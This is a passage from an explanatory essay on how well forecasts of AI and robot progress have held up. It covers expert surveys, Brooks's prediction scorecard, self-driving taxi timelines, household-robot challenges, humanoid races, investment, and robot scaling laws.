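|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 round had 2,778 participants, so small samples can't explain the gap. Changes in the questionnaire can't explain it either, because almost all the questions stayed the same in the first three rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). One possible cause is that the automation question followed questions about particular occupations, which may have made participants think of difficult jobs.

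AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. The team invited people at 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. They think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey samples from.

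Over eight years, the surveyed researchers' expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years to 18. All three revisions moved the date earlier, which is weak evidence that the researchers adjusted too slowly. The participants changed between survey rounds, but the pattern is consistent with the low forecasts for the MATH benchmark.

Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. In 2016, researchers asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence said in 40 years, but those asked for the probability in 40 years' time said 30%. For writing a top-forty song, the same change in wording lowered the estimated chance within ten years from 50% to 27.5%. AI Impacts considers it a consistent pattern that people sound more pessimistic when asked for probabilities. Levermore sampled ten tasks and found this pattern in five, no difference in three and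 the reverse in two.

Readers can also misunderstand a forecasting question. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, economists, policy experts and superforecasters. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched events. An expert could expect 23% of the panel to say so and still be almost certain that the majority would not. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to comments under *Introducing LEAP*.

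Because of these effects, a survey date for a robotics takeoff is hard to interpret without the exact question. Experts might give answers decades apart to similar-sounding questions such as "When will robots be able to do any manual job?" and "When could robots replace every manual worker?"

### Forecasts for the next year

At the end of 2024, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, forecast what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

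| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; expert level = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
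| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

On the four benchmarks that use percentages, the forecasts missed by about 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have missed by about 30. This is good evidence that informed people can predict benchmarks a year ahead.

The forecasters did much worse on revenue than on benchmarks, partly because they started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many of them expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, which was still too low. Robot sales could likewise grow faster or slower than robot skills improve, so a good record of predicting benchmarks doesn't show that a forecaster can predict demand.

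The expert panel's forecasts have looked too low so far. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

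As a reader commented under the institute's article, the set had only 15 problems, which makes the miss less dramatic. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the forecast of 14% corresponds to about two. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems between them. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, and a high score by chance was more likely here because the panel was forecasting the best result from any model. The forecast was too low, but a difference of three programming problems is a weak basis for judging by how much.

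The panel also forecast results from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes 80% of the time. On 20 April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports. The experts' forecast implied that the record would double about every seven months. It doubled in the first three weeks, though this partly reflects when METR chose to publish. Their forecast will be right only if the record barely moves in the rest of the year.

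### Right direction, wrong year

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group later graded its own predictions and concluded that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026 it had raised that estimate to about 75%. At a constant 65%, a milestone that the scenario placed 24 months ahead would take 37 months, and at 75% it would take 32. An error of a quarter to a third in pace is respectable for such a bold scenario, but it delays later milestones by more months than earlier ones.

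The grade is also too unstable to extrapolate very far. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the group, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". A reader who had used the 65% figure to push every later date back by half would apparently have had to undo much of that correction within the year.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year for the next twelve months and publicly grades them itself. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The predictions have no stated probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the forecasters were calibrated. A 48% hit rate would be very good for events they thought had a 20% chance, but poor for events they thought nearly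 certain.

They attribute most of their misses to timing. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked it as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. In an analysis of the predictions made through 2024, which gave half credit for partial hits, they scored 75% on what companies would do and 63% on research, but only 44% on hardware and 38% on investment. Only eight predictions were about hardware and four about investment, so these differences may be due to chance. The low scores are still discouraging for predictions about robots, which depend on both hardware and investment.

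### Older forecasts of technology

Studies of older forecasts cover longer periods and more fields. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel of experts judge the list for a 2002 study, and they found that fewer than half of the predictions had come true on time. The exceptions were computers and communications, where about 80% were right. Albright linked this to long, steady trends of rising capability and falling cost, which also made solar power predictable.

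In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and found them quite accurate overall. But the forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about technologies with physical effects. A robot combines both kinds of technology, so it may be easier to predict when its software will be good enough than when the whole machine will be.

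Carie Mullins and her colleagues compared larger collections of technology forecasts with what happened. In a 2013 paper, they found that numerical methods did better than expert opinion and that short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones.

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, reviewed the evidence on forecasts made ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was not enough to determine how good people are at making them. Most old forecasts were too vague to grade and came without probabilities. The difficulty of a prediction is also hard to judge in hindsight, so Kahn and Wiener's successes with computers might reflect insight or easy questions. These problems also affect Albright's hit rates and Kott and Perconti's, so neither study's rates can be used as the probability that a predicted date for robots is right.

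### From one year to ten

The best argument for relying on short-range records is that forecasting skill seems to carry over between subjects, so it might also carry over from short-range to long-range forecasts. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Nobody has shown that this ratio holds at longer ranges, but if it did, a superforecaster looking ten years ahead would do as well as an ordinary forecaster looking two years ahead.

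In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks. The most accurate participants were no closer to agreement about the distant future than the others. Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey, participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about the same on their predictions for 2025 as those who expected it later.

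This makes sense if the two camps disagree about something that next year's scores can't settle. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades. They disagree mainly about how well high benchmark scores translate into useful work. In robotics, two people could both correctly predict next year's success rate at folding towels while one expects a takeoff in 2032 and the other in 2060, because they disagree about whether that skill will transfer to other tasks.

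There is also a mathematical reason why a good one-year record says little about a ten-year forecast. Suppose that a forecaster's estimate of the cost of robot labour typically goes wrong by 20% a year. If her errors are as likely to be too high as too low, they partly cancel. If they always go the same way, they compound. After $T$ years the typical error is a factor of

$$1.2^{\sqrt{T}} \ \text{if the errors are independent}, \qquad 1.2^{T} \ \text{if they always go the same way}$$

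The two kinds of error are identical after one year. After ten years, her estimate is off by a factor of 1.8 with one and 6.2 with the other. If costs fall 15% a year, the crossing-time formula gives date errors of about 3.5 and 11 years. It would take several years of forecasts to begin to show which kind of error she makes.

Since 2022, experts have mostly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives two interpretations. Some forecasting researchers count the low forecasts as a single correlated miss and think future errors are equally likely to be too high or too low. Others think AI is an unusual field, where reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws works better than starting from base rates and adjusting slightly. If they are right, experts' forecasts would continue to be too low, and a ten-year forecast built on base rates would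 predict advances much too late.

The record doesn't yet show which of these readings is right, and switching to the big idea has its own risks. Forecasters on Metaculus cut about 20 years from their date for general AI after GPT-3, added about 15 back for no obvious reason, and then cut the date again in spring 2022, mainly after Google published results for PaLM that confirmed an existing trend. Alexander still argues against discarding such forecasts, because he says people who do so tend to replace them with a guess that errs in the direction they already preferred.

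AI systems may eventually provide the missing tests of long-range forecasting. They now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and developers can give them only data from before a certain date, then ask about events that have since happened. In principle, a system with no knowledge of anything after 2005 could make hundreds of twenty-year technology forecasts in an afternoon. But despite their short-range record on other subjects, these systems have made the usual mistake of underestimating AI progress. Astral Codex Ten lists one such underestimate from summer 2026, when the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved math problems, within the year.

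## How predictions about robots have turned out

Few people have published dated forecasts about robots, but some of those forecasts are old enough to check. The case for moving forecasts of robot deployment later is much stronger than the case for moving forecasts of robot demonstrations earlier. Many people believe that forecasters make both errors, predicting demonstrations too late and deployment too early. Outside robotics, there are examples of each. Forecasts of AI scores on the MATH benchmark were too low, and Hinton's forecast about radiologists put deployment too early.

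### Self-driving cars

In 1987, Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself, with people aboard, for 20 kilometres along a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes the next 30 years as slow, incremental progress.

In 2000, the US Congress set a goal that a third of the army's ground combat vehicles should operate without crews by 2015. To speed up the research, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a desert race for driverless vehicles in March 2004. The course was about 142 miles long, and the best vehicle covered a little over seven. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Few people who watched the first race would have expected that within two years. But by 2015, the army still had nothing close to the fleet Congress wanted.

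Companies then began to name dates. Ford said in 2016 that it would have fully autonomous cars in a ride service by 2021. General Motors said in 2017 that it would launch a service in 2019, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. All three missed their dates. General Motors later ran driverless taxis in San Francisco through its subsidiary Cruise, but suspended them in late 2023 after one dragged an injured pedestrian along the street. It closed the business in 2024.

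In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Brooks tracks 20 predictions by executives about self-driving cars, using a chart he has shown since 2017. Eighteen should have come true by the end of 2025, but by his grading none did, even late. He grades strictly and doesn't count a car as self-driving if a remote worker sometimes helps it. All the companies needed to solve the same problem, so the 18 failures are closer to one large mistake than to 18 separate ones. Executives who are raising money also have a reason to name an early date, whatever they believe.

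Waymo, which began as a Google project, started testing its cars on public roads in 2009. By late 2017, it had cars driving around the Phoenix area with nobody inside. It opened a driverless service to the public in some Phoenix suburbs in 2020, 11 years after the road tests began, and let anyone in San Francisco hail a car in 2024, 15 years after they began.

Waymo's robotaxi service is growing quickly but is still small. One estimate based on the company's public statements put its fleet at about 1,800 cars in five cities in August 2025. A year later it had permission to operate about 4,000 in San Francisco alone, according to Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, though the number on the road may be lower. Waymo plans to be in ten US cities by the end of 2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks expects it to succeed, although it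 pulled back from driving on freeways in May after several safety incidents. Its only real American rival, Amazon's Zoox, serves small areas of Las Vegas and San Francisco. A fleet of 5,000 robotaxis would be about 0.002% of the roughly 260 million cars in the United States.

### Why rare situations took so long

In November 2025, a delivery truck was parked outside Brooks's house on a steep San Francisco street, with a nine-foot load sticking out from the back. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked straight at it until it backed up. It tried twice more, then turned round, probably on a remote worker's instructions. Almost any human driver would have understood at once that the truck was not about to move.

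A car might drive for years without meeting that exact problem, but there are a great many problems of the same kind. Suppose that developers fix each type of problem the first time a car meets it. Suppose also that the types range evenly from common to very rare, so that there are as many that occur once every 1,000 to 10,000 miles as there are that occur once every 10,000 to 100,000. If $\lambda$ is how often a type occurs per mile, the number of types with rates near $\lambda$ is then proportional to $1/\lambda$. After $t$ miles of testing, the chance that no car has yet met a given type is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the rate of failures that remain is

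$$R(t) = \int_0^\infty \lambda\, e^{-\lambda t}\,\frac{c}{\lambda}\,d\lambda = \frac{c}{t}$$

where $c$ is a constant. To make failures ten times rarer, the cars have to drive ten times as far. A car that fails once every 1,000 miles makes for an excellent demonstration, since it can drive all day without trouble. Getting from there to one failure every million miles takes 1,000 times as much driving. If the total distance doubles every year, that is ten years' work.

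The calculation assumes an even spread, and developers can practise some rare situations in simulation. But it shows how an honest engineer could watch a nearly perfect test drive and be wrong about the launch date by a decade. Holson, a roboticist who has set challenges for household robots, describes a similar problem with them in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Each step towards handling new situations seems to take about ten times as much data.

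Proving that a car is safe takes a long time too. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in $N$ miles, a company has to drive about $3N$ miles without one, because $e^{-3}$ is about 5%. American drivers have a fatal crash roughly once every 100 million miles. To prove that its cars match that record, a company would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash, preferably without changing the software.

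Some problems appear only in large fleets. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars could treat a dark light as a stop sign, but they sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that the workers fell behind, and waiting cars blocked junctions across the city. Waymo said that the same procedure had worked well in smaller power cuts, and a test with 20 cars would probably not have revealed the problem.

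Companies can launch before they have solved every rare problem if they hire people to handle the rest. Waymo, for example, has remote staff and also pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Hiring these workers allows an earlier launch but makes each car more expensive to run, so it may delay the point at which the business can grow without losing money.

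### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. He is a former MIT professor who helped found iRobot, and he now has a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has some commercial interest in people doubting humanoids. He dated most of his predictions "no earlier than" a given year, others "by" a given year, and a few "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

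He predicts how soon a technology will arrive from how far it has already come. If nobody has demonstrated it even in a laboratory, he assumes it is very far away. If there are only prototypes, it is still far away. If people already use something similar on a large scale, the new version may arrive fairly soon, provided people want it. The table gives some of the results, using his own updates of January and July 2026.

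| Prediction made in 2018 | Date | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 large US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo was aiming for ten by the end of 2026 |
| A driverless taxi that can stop anywhere, in one major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo offered something close in San Francisco in 2024, with remote help |
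| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A robot that carries a package from a van into a house | Laboratory: not before 2025. In use: not before 2028 | No convincing demonstration |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory: not before 2026. Affordable product: not before 2035 | No demonstration that Brooks accepts |
| A conversational agent with long-term memory of context | Laboratory: not before 2023. In use: 2025 | Brooks says he was too optimistic |

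Brooks concludes that his predictions held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall. Many readers in 2018 thought him far too gloomy, so this is good evidence that even a sceptic with four decades of experience can expect some deployments too soon.

Brooks's correct predictions should not be read as accurate dates, however. A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" 2027 can fail only if it happens sooner. His prediction about electric cars counts as correct, although he now calls the date wildly optimistic. Predictions that something will happen "by" a certain year are a harder test, and he made fewer of them. He was right that the next big thing would come by 2027, but wrong that tourists would be taking suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026. He also thinks his prediction that a major city will ban human drivers from a large area by 2031 is in serious danger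 of being wrong.

Brooks's worst error in the other direction was about driverless taxis. If remote help is allowed, Waymo reached his 2032 milestone eight years early. Brooks puts this in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what he predicted but depend on people behind the scenes, rather than marking it as a simple miss. The distinction matters much more for estimating how much labour robots will save than it does to passengers. He also predicted that a more limited driverless taxi service would not open in a major US city before 2022 (2021 in his later scorecards, although he says he hasn't changed the wording). By a lenient standard, Waymo's service in the Phoenix suburbs beat both dates.

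SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket is the clearest case of a deployment that came sooner than experts expected. It had flown 46 times when Brooks made his list and 582 times by January 2026, so the total grew about 38% a year for eight years. Brooks made no specific prediction about this rocket, but he says he did not foresee anything like it. About half of the launches were for SpaceX itself, mostly to put up its own communications satellites, so the company didn't have to wait to convince customers. A robot maker that filled its own factories with its robots could also grow much faster than outside demand would suggest.

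The futurist Roy Amara said that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run (quoted in Brooks, 2017), and Falcon 9 fits this pattern. Brooks's example is satellite navigation. The US military launched the first satellites in 1978, first used the system in combat in 1991 and didn't generally trust it until the early 2000s, but it now helps run power grids and farms. If robots follow the same pattern, forecasters would predict the takeoff too early and underestimate its long-term effects.

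Brooks thinks adoption is slow even when nothing technical stands in the way. IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet, was ready in 1996, and he says his method would have predicted universal use by about 2010. At the end of 2017, its share of traffic ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on the type of traffic. In his view, software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, hardware takes longer, and a technology needs over 50 years to reshape the economy. When a reader suggested that AI might have shortened these periods, Brooks answered that people always believe their own time is different. His warning is fair, but it doesn't prove the periods are fixed, and his own figures for Falcon 9 show that a complicated machine can spread much faster than an expert expects.

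### Household chores in three months

Household robots provide the best support for the first half of the claim. In September 2025, Holson set 15 challenges in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five categories. The tasks included using a key, cleaning a greasy pan and hanging up a dress shirt. To win a medal, a team had to submit an uncut video of a general-purpose robot doing the task by itself, taking at most ten times as long as Holson had.

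Holson chose tasks that he thought would require new methods. Robots mostly learned by copying hundreds of recordings of a person steering them through a task. The recordings contained little information about touch or force, which he believed a robot would need for turning a key or spreading peanut butter. He later told Scientific American that he had expected robots to complete the first bronze tasks within a month or two, silver and gold ones over the next six months, and the hardest after a year or a year and a half. In his original post, though, he had put the dress shirt task three to ten years away.

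The robotics company Physical Intelligence published its results about three months after the challenge. Scientific American credits it with 11 of the 15 tasks. The company's own account, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), describes ten tasks completed within the rules and one, peeling an orange, in which the robot broke the rules by using a metal tool. Two other groups completed two of the bronze tasks. Most of the tasks needed less than nine hours of new recordings, because the company started from a model it had already trained on a wide range of robot data. A comparison model without that training never completed a task.

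Holson had underestimated what cameras could do. Physical Intelligence's robots had no force sensors, but a camera near the fingers showed the knife bending and the bread squashing as the robot spread the peanut butter. This counts against one of Brooks's arguments about humanoids, that their developers are collecting the wrong data and ignoring forces. But the robots succeeded only 52% of the time on average, so the result doesn't refute his prediction that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

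A success rate of 52% is more than enough to win medals. If a robot succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one good video in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 5%, a team that films 45 attempts has a 90% chance of filming at least one success. A customer might need $p$ to be 99% or more. Developers also choose the table, the lighting and the sock for a demonstration, and Holson warns that the robots might fail if any of these changed. The robot still couldn't do the shirt task because its gripper was too wide to fit into the sleeve.

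Holson used to think that home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six. He says he had expected a long wait before a robot could do anything useful in a home, even as a demonstration. It makes sense to remove that wait from the forecast. But if it accounted for the nine years he cut, he is allowing as little as six years between the first good videos and a product, and he points out that Waymo needed 15. Since he says "at least", his forecast also allows for a much later date.

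### Laundry and running

AI Impacts' 2016 survey of researchers included three tasks that need a physical robot. Levermore lists the median answers, which give these dates when counted from 2016.

| Task | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop worker | 2018 | About 2022 | 2026 |
| Beat the fastest people over 5 kilometres with a two-legged robot | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 |
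| Assemble any LEGO set | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 |

Robots had done none of these when Levermore checked in February 2023, but three tasks are very little evidence. The researchers' answers implied a roughly 50% chance that robots would have done the laundry task by then, and a little over 10% for each of the other two. If the tasks were independent, the chance that all three would still be undone was about 40%, so the result was not very surprising.

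The laundry forecast looks bad now. Researchers gave a 90% chance that a robot would match a shop worker by 2026, but robots typically take three to ten times as long as people to do manual tasks. Experts put this demonstration date too early, which goes against the first half of the claim. This is probably because the survey asked for human speed and quality, which is closer to what a buyer would demand than to what a team needs for a video.

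The running forecast was almost exactly right. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a humanoid made by the phone company Honor won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) gives the human record as 57 minutes and 20 seconds. At the robot's pace, 5 kilometres would take just under 12 minutes, while the human record for that distance is about twelve and a half minutes. The robot steered itself, but it crashed into a barricade near the end and people had to help it up. A remote-controlled robot from the same company was two minutes faster.

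A year earlier, the winning robot in the first race of this kind took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, so the winner's speed rose by a factor of 3.2. Nobody can say how many years of progress that represents, because AI Impacts' measure of a discontinuity requires the earlier rate of improvement, and a single earlier race doesn't provide one. The new time came about 11 years early if running robots had previously become 10% faster each year, but only about two years early if they had become 50% faster each year. Extrapolating from the two races isn't reliable either, since another improvement of the same size would produce a robot that runs at 80 kilometres an hour in 2027.

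Part of the improvement probably came from a change in who competed. In 2025, 21 robots entered and six finished. In 2026 there were more than 100, and a large electronics company joined with a purpose-built machine that had long legs and liquid cooling. Sprint times also improved. SBS reports that two robots beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record of 9.58 seconds in August 2026, while the previous year's winner had needed more than 20 seconds. The sprinters had trouble braking and ran into a thick mat behind the finish line.

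Running requires strong motors, good cooling and balance, which would also help a robot in a warehouse, but a runner doesn't have to pick anything up. The roboticist Alan Fern, quoted by Smithsonian magazine, thinks the race reflects Chinese manufacturing of robot hardware more than any scientific advance. Roberts, a robotics professor in Australia, considers the non-sporting events at August's robot games a better test of usefulness. In those events, a cable may lie at the wrong angle or a package may shift, and the robot has to notice the problem and decide what to do. A forecaster who moved up her date for household robots because of the half-marathon would be assuming that running and handling objects improve together. The survey's tasks suggest that they don't, since robots now outrun everyone but still fold shirts slowly.

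### Investors and customers

Robot forecasts can also go wrong when they predict one thing from evidence about another. The State of AI Report predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off because companies would struggle to find paying customers. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, according to State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*. Figure, the company whose robots tidied unfamiliar homes in September 2026, raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its valuation 19 months earlier.

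The forecasters may still have been right about the customers. They had assumed that investors would wait for proof that the robots were useful, but investors put money in because foundation models might make the robots useful later. State of AI now says that a robotics forecast should specify whether it is about technical ability, repeat orders, profit per robot or willingness to invest.

Optimists can make the opposite mistake of taking investment as a sign that useful robots are close. In August 2026, Fortune's *Home robots* reported that one robot maker's chief executive thought robots were still years from a "ChatGPT moment", although investors had just sent his company's shares up 460%. An executive at Boston Dynamics, which makes some of the best-known humanoids, said in an interview quoted by Longreads that he wasn't sure the company believed in home humanoids in the foreseeable future.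 Both executives would benefit from optimism, so their doubts deserve more weight than their competitors' promises.

The sceptics seem to be right about 2026. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus forecast that home humanoids would be "all demo and very little product" during the year. A humanoid that does household chores is now on sale for $20,000, but according to Fortune it still needs help. Brooks cites a much bolder forecast from the head of a humanoid company, who expects robots in 10% of US households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030.

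Investment can affect when a takeoff happens. It pays for recordings, test sites and larger models, which can bring demonstrations forward and may shorten the work of making a robot reliable. But it doesn't guarantee that a customer who has used one robot will order a second.

### How long the gap lasts

Given how past predictions have turned out, forecasters have good reason to expect robots to be deployed later than a company says. They have much less reason to expect demonstrations earlier than predicted, because that record is mixed. Robots have done some chores ahead of schedule but have yet to win a laundry-folding race. It is harder to say how far to push a company's deployment date back.

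In some jobs, robots go into use soon after they are demonstrated. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes two businesses that were using Physical Intelligence's model by February 2026, two months after the company published its household results. At a cleaner's, a laundry robot from Weave Robotics worked by itself 92% of the time, and in a warehouse, a robot packed 165 items an hour. People still step in when something goes wrong, and one of Physical Intelligence's customers mentions a remote team that does this.

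If the laundry robot needs a person's help 8% of the time, one person could look after at most 12 robots, and fewer in practice because several would sometimes need help at once. Twelve robots per person might be enough, since that ratio would give the $30,000 robot in the earlier example, which works at a quarter of human speed, a payback time of about 36 weeks. Laundry also suits robots because the workplace hardly changes and a dropped shirt does no harm. A taxi has neither advantage. A home robot is somewhere between the two, since most of its mistakes would be harmless but every home is different and some have toddlers.

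Even with a good comparison, the length of the gap depends on which demonstration you count from, and for driverless taxis several choices are reasonable.

| Demonstration | Years until public rides near Phoenix (2020) | Years until anyone could ride in San Francisco (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway drive near Munich, 1987 | 33 | 37 |
| Desert race, 2005 | 15 | 19 |
| Google's road tests, 2009 | 11 | 15 |

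Someone in 1987 who knew that driverless taxis would arrive 11 years after the decisive demonstration could easily have mistaken the Munich drive for that demonstration and predicted taxis in 1998. People who watched a robot make a peanut butter sandwich in December 2025 have the same problem, because they can't tell whether that demonstration was the decisive one. If the video was equivalent to Google's road tests, and home robots take as long as taxis did, they will go on sale to the public in about 2036. If it was equivalent to the Munich drive, the date is about 2058.

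## Whether trends in robot learning can give a date

Comparing home robots with driverless taxis gives dates more than twenty years apart. Extending a measured trend might do better, as it did for the cost of solar power, but a forecaster who wants a date from a trend needs four things:

- a measure that tracks how useful robots are to buyers;
- a stable rate of improvement on that measure;
- the level at which buyers would want robots in large numbers;
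- a forecast of whatever drives the improvement, such as training data.

A forecaster could use the crossing-time formula if she had a steady trend in performance, the growth rate of training data, and the level of performance buyers need. Robot researchers have recently found some very steady trends, but mostly in how well models predict movements, which buyers don't pay for. Training data is growing fast, but nobody knows how long that will last. The biggest unknown is the level buyers need, because it is unclear how good a model's predictions must be before a robot can do a job reliably in an unfamiliar place.

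### Robot scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that links a model's error to the amount of data or computing power that its developers use to train it. The usual form is a power law:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the error, $D$ is the amount of data, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to their results. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, ten times as much data cuts the error by 21%, and the next tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by 21%. Progress therefore stays steady only if developers can keep multiplying their data.

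One of the cleanest results for robots comes from human video. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of it, mostly from cameras on people's heads as they worked in homes, shops and factories. Each model then had to predict the wrist and hand movements in 2,000 recordings that it had not seen. The error fell by almost exactly the same amount each time the data doubled:

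$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln D$$

The fit is nearly perfect, with an R² of 0.9983 (1 would mean that every point lay on the line). The paper gives $D$ in hours, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, so $D$ is presumably in thousands of hours. Even then, the line reaches zero at about 3 million hours, roughly 150 times the largest amount tested. No model can predict human movements without error, so the error must start falling more slowly before that point. Zheng and colleagues don't extrapolate beyond the range they measured.

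Other academic work suggests that such laws are common but don't carry over well from one design to another. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* reports power laws like those of language models for models that imitate behaviour and models that predict how their surroundings will change. But the constants in these laws depended heavily on details such as the tokenizer, which splits a model's input into pieces. A forecaster who fitted the law to one design could therefore have the wrong rate for the next.

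Hours of data may also be the wrong thing to count, because two datasets of the same length could differ greatly in how useful they are. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which robots coped better with new situations as the training data covered more places and objects, while extra demonstrations soon stopped helping. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) instead varied the robots, training a single control system on about 1,000 simulated bodies, including humanoids and robots with four or six legs. The system could then control real robots without further training.

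### From prediction error to finished jobs

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether better predictions of human hand movements led to better robot performance. They trained each model further on five tasks for a robot with dexterous hands: rolling up a shirt, sorting cards, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe. The average score rose from 0.30 for the model with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 for the one with 20,000. These scores include partial credit, so a robot that rolls the shirt neatly but never puts it in the basket gets 0.8.

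This score is closer to what buyers want, but any date extrapolated from it depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose a buyer needs a score of 0.99 and the amount of video doubles every year. Two simple curves that both pass through 0.30 and 0.71 give very different waits.

| Assumed pattern | Video needed for a score of 0.99 | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of data adds the same number of points | About 155,000 hours | 3 years |
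| Each doubling removes the same percentage of the remaining shortfall | About 1.9 billion hours | 16.5 years |

Between 1,000 and 20,000 hours, the two curves are never more than 0.05 apart. With about ten trials per task for each trained model, it would be hard to tell which curve is right. The faster curve can't hold for long, because it would soon exceed a perfect score, but it might hold long enough to affect the predicted date.

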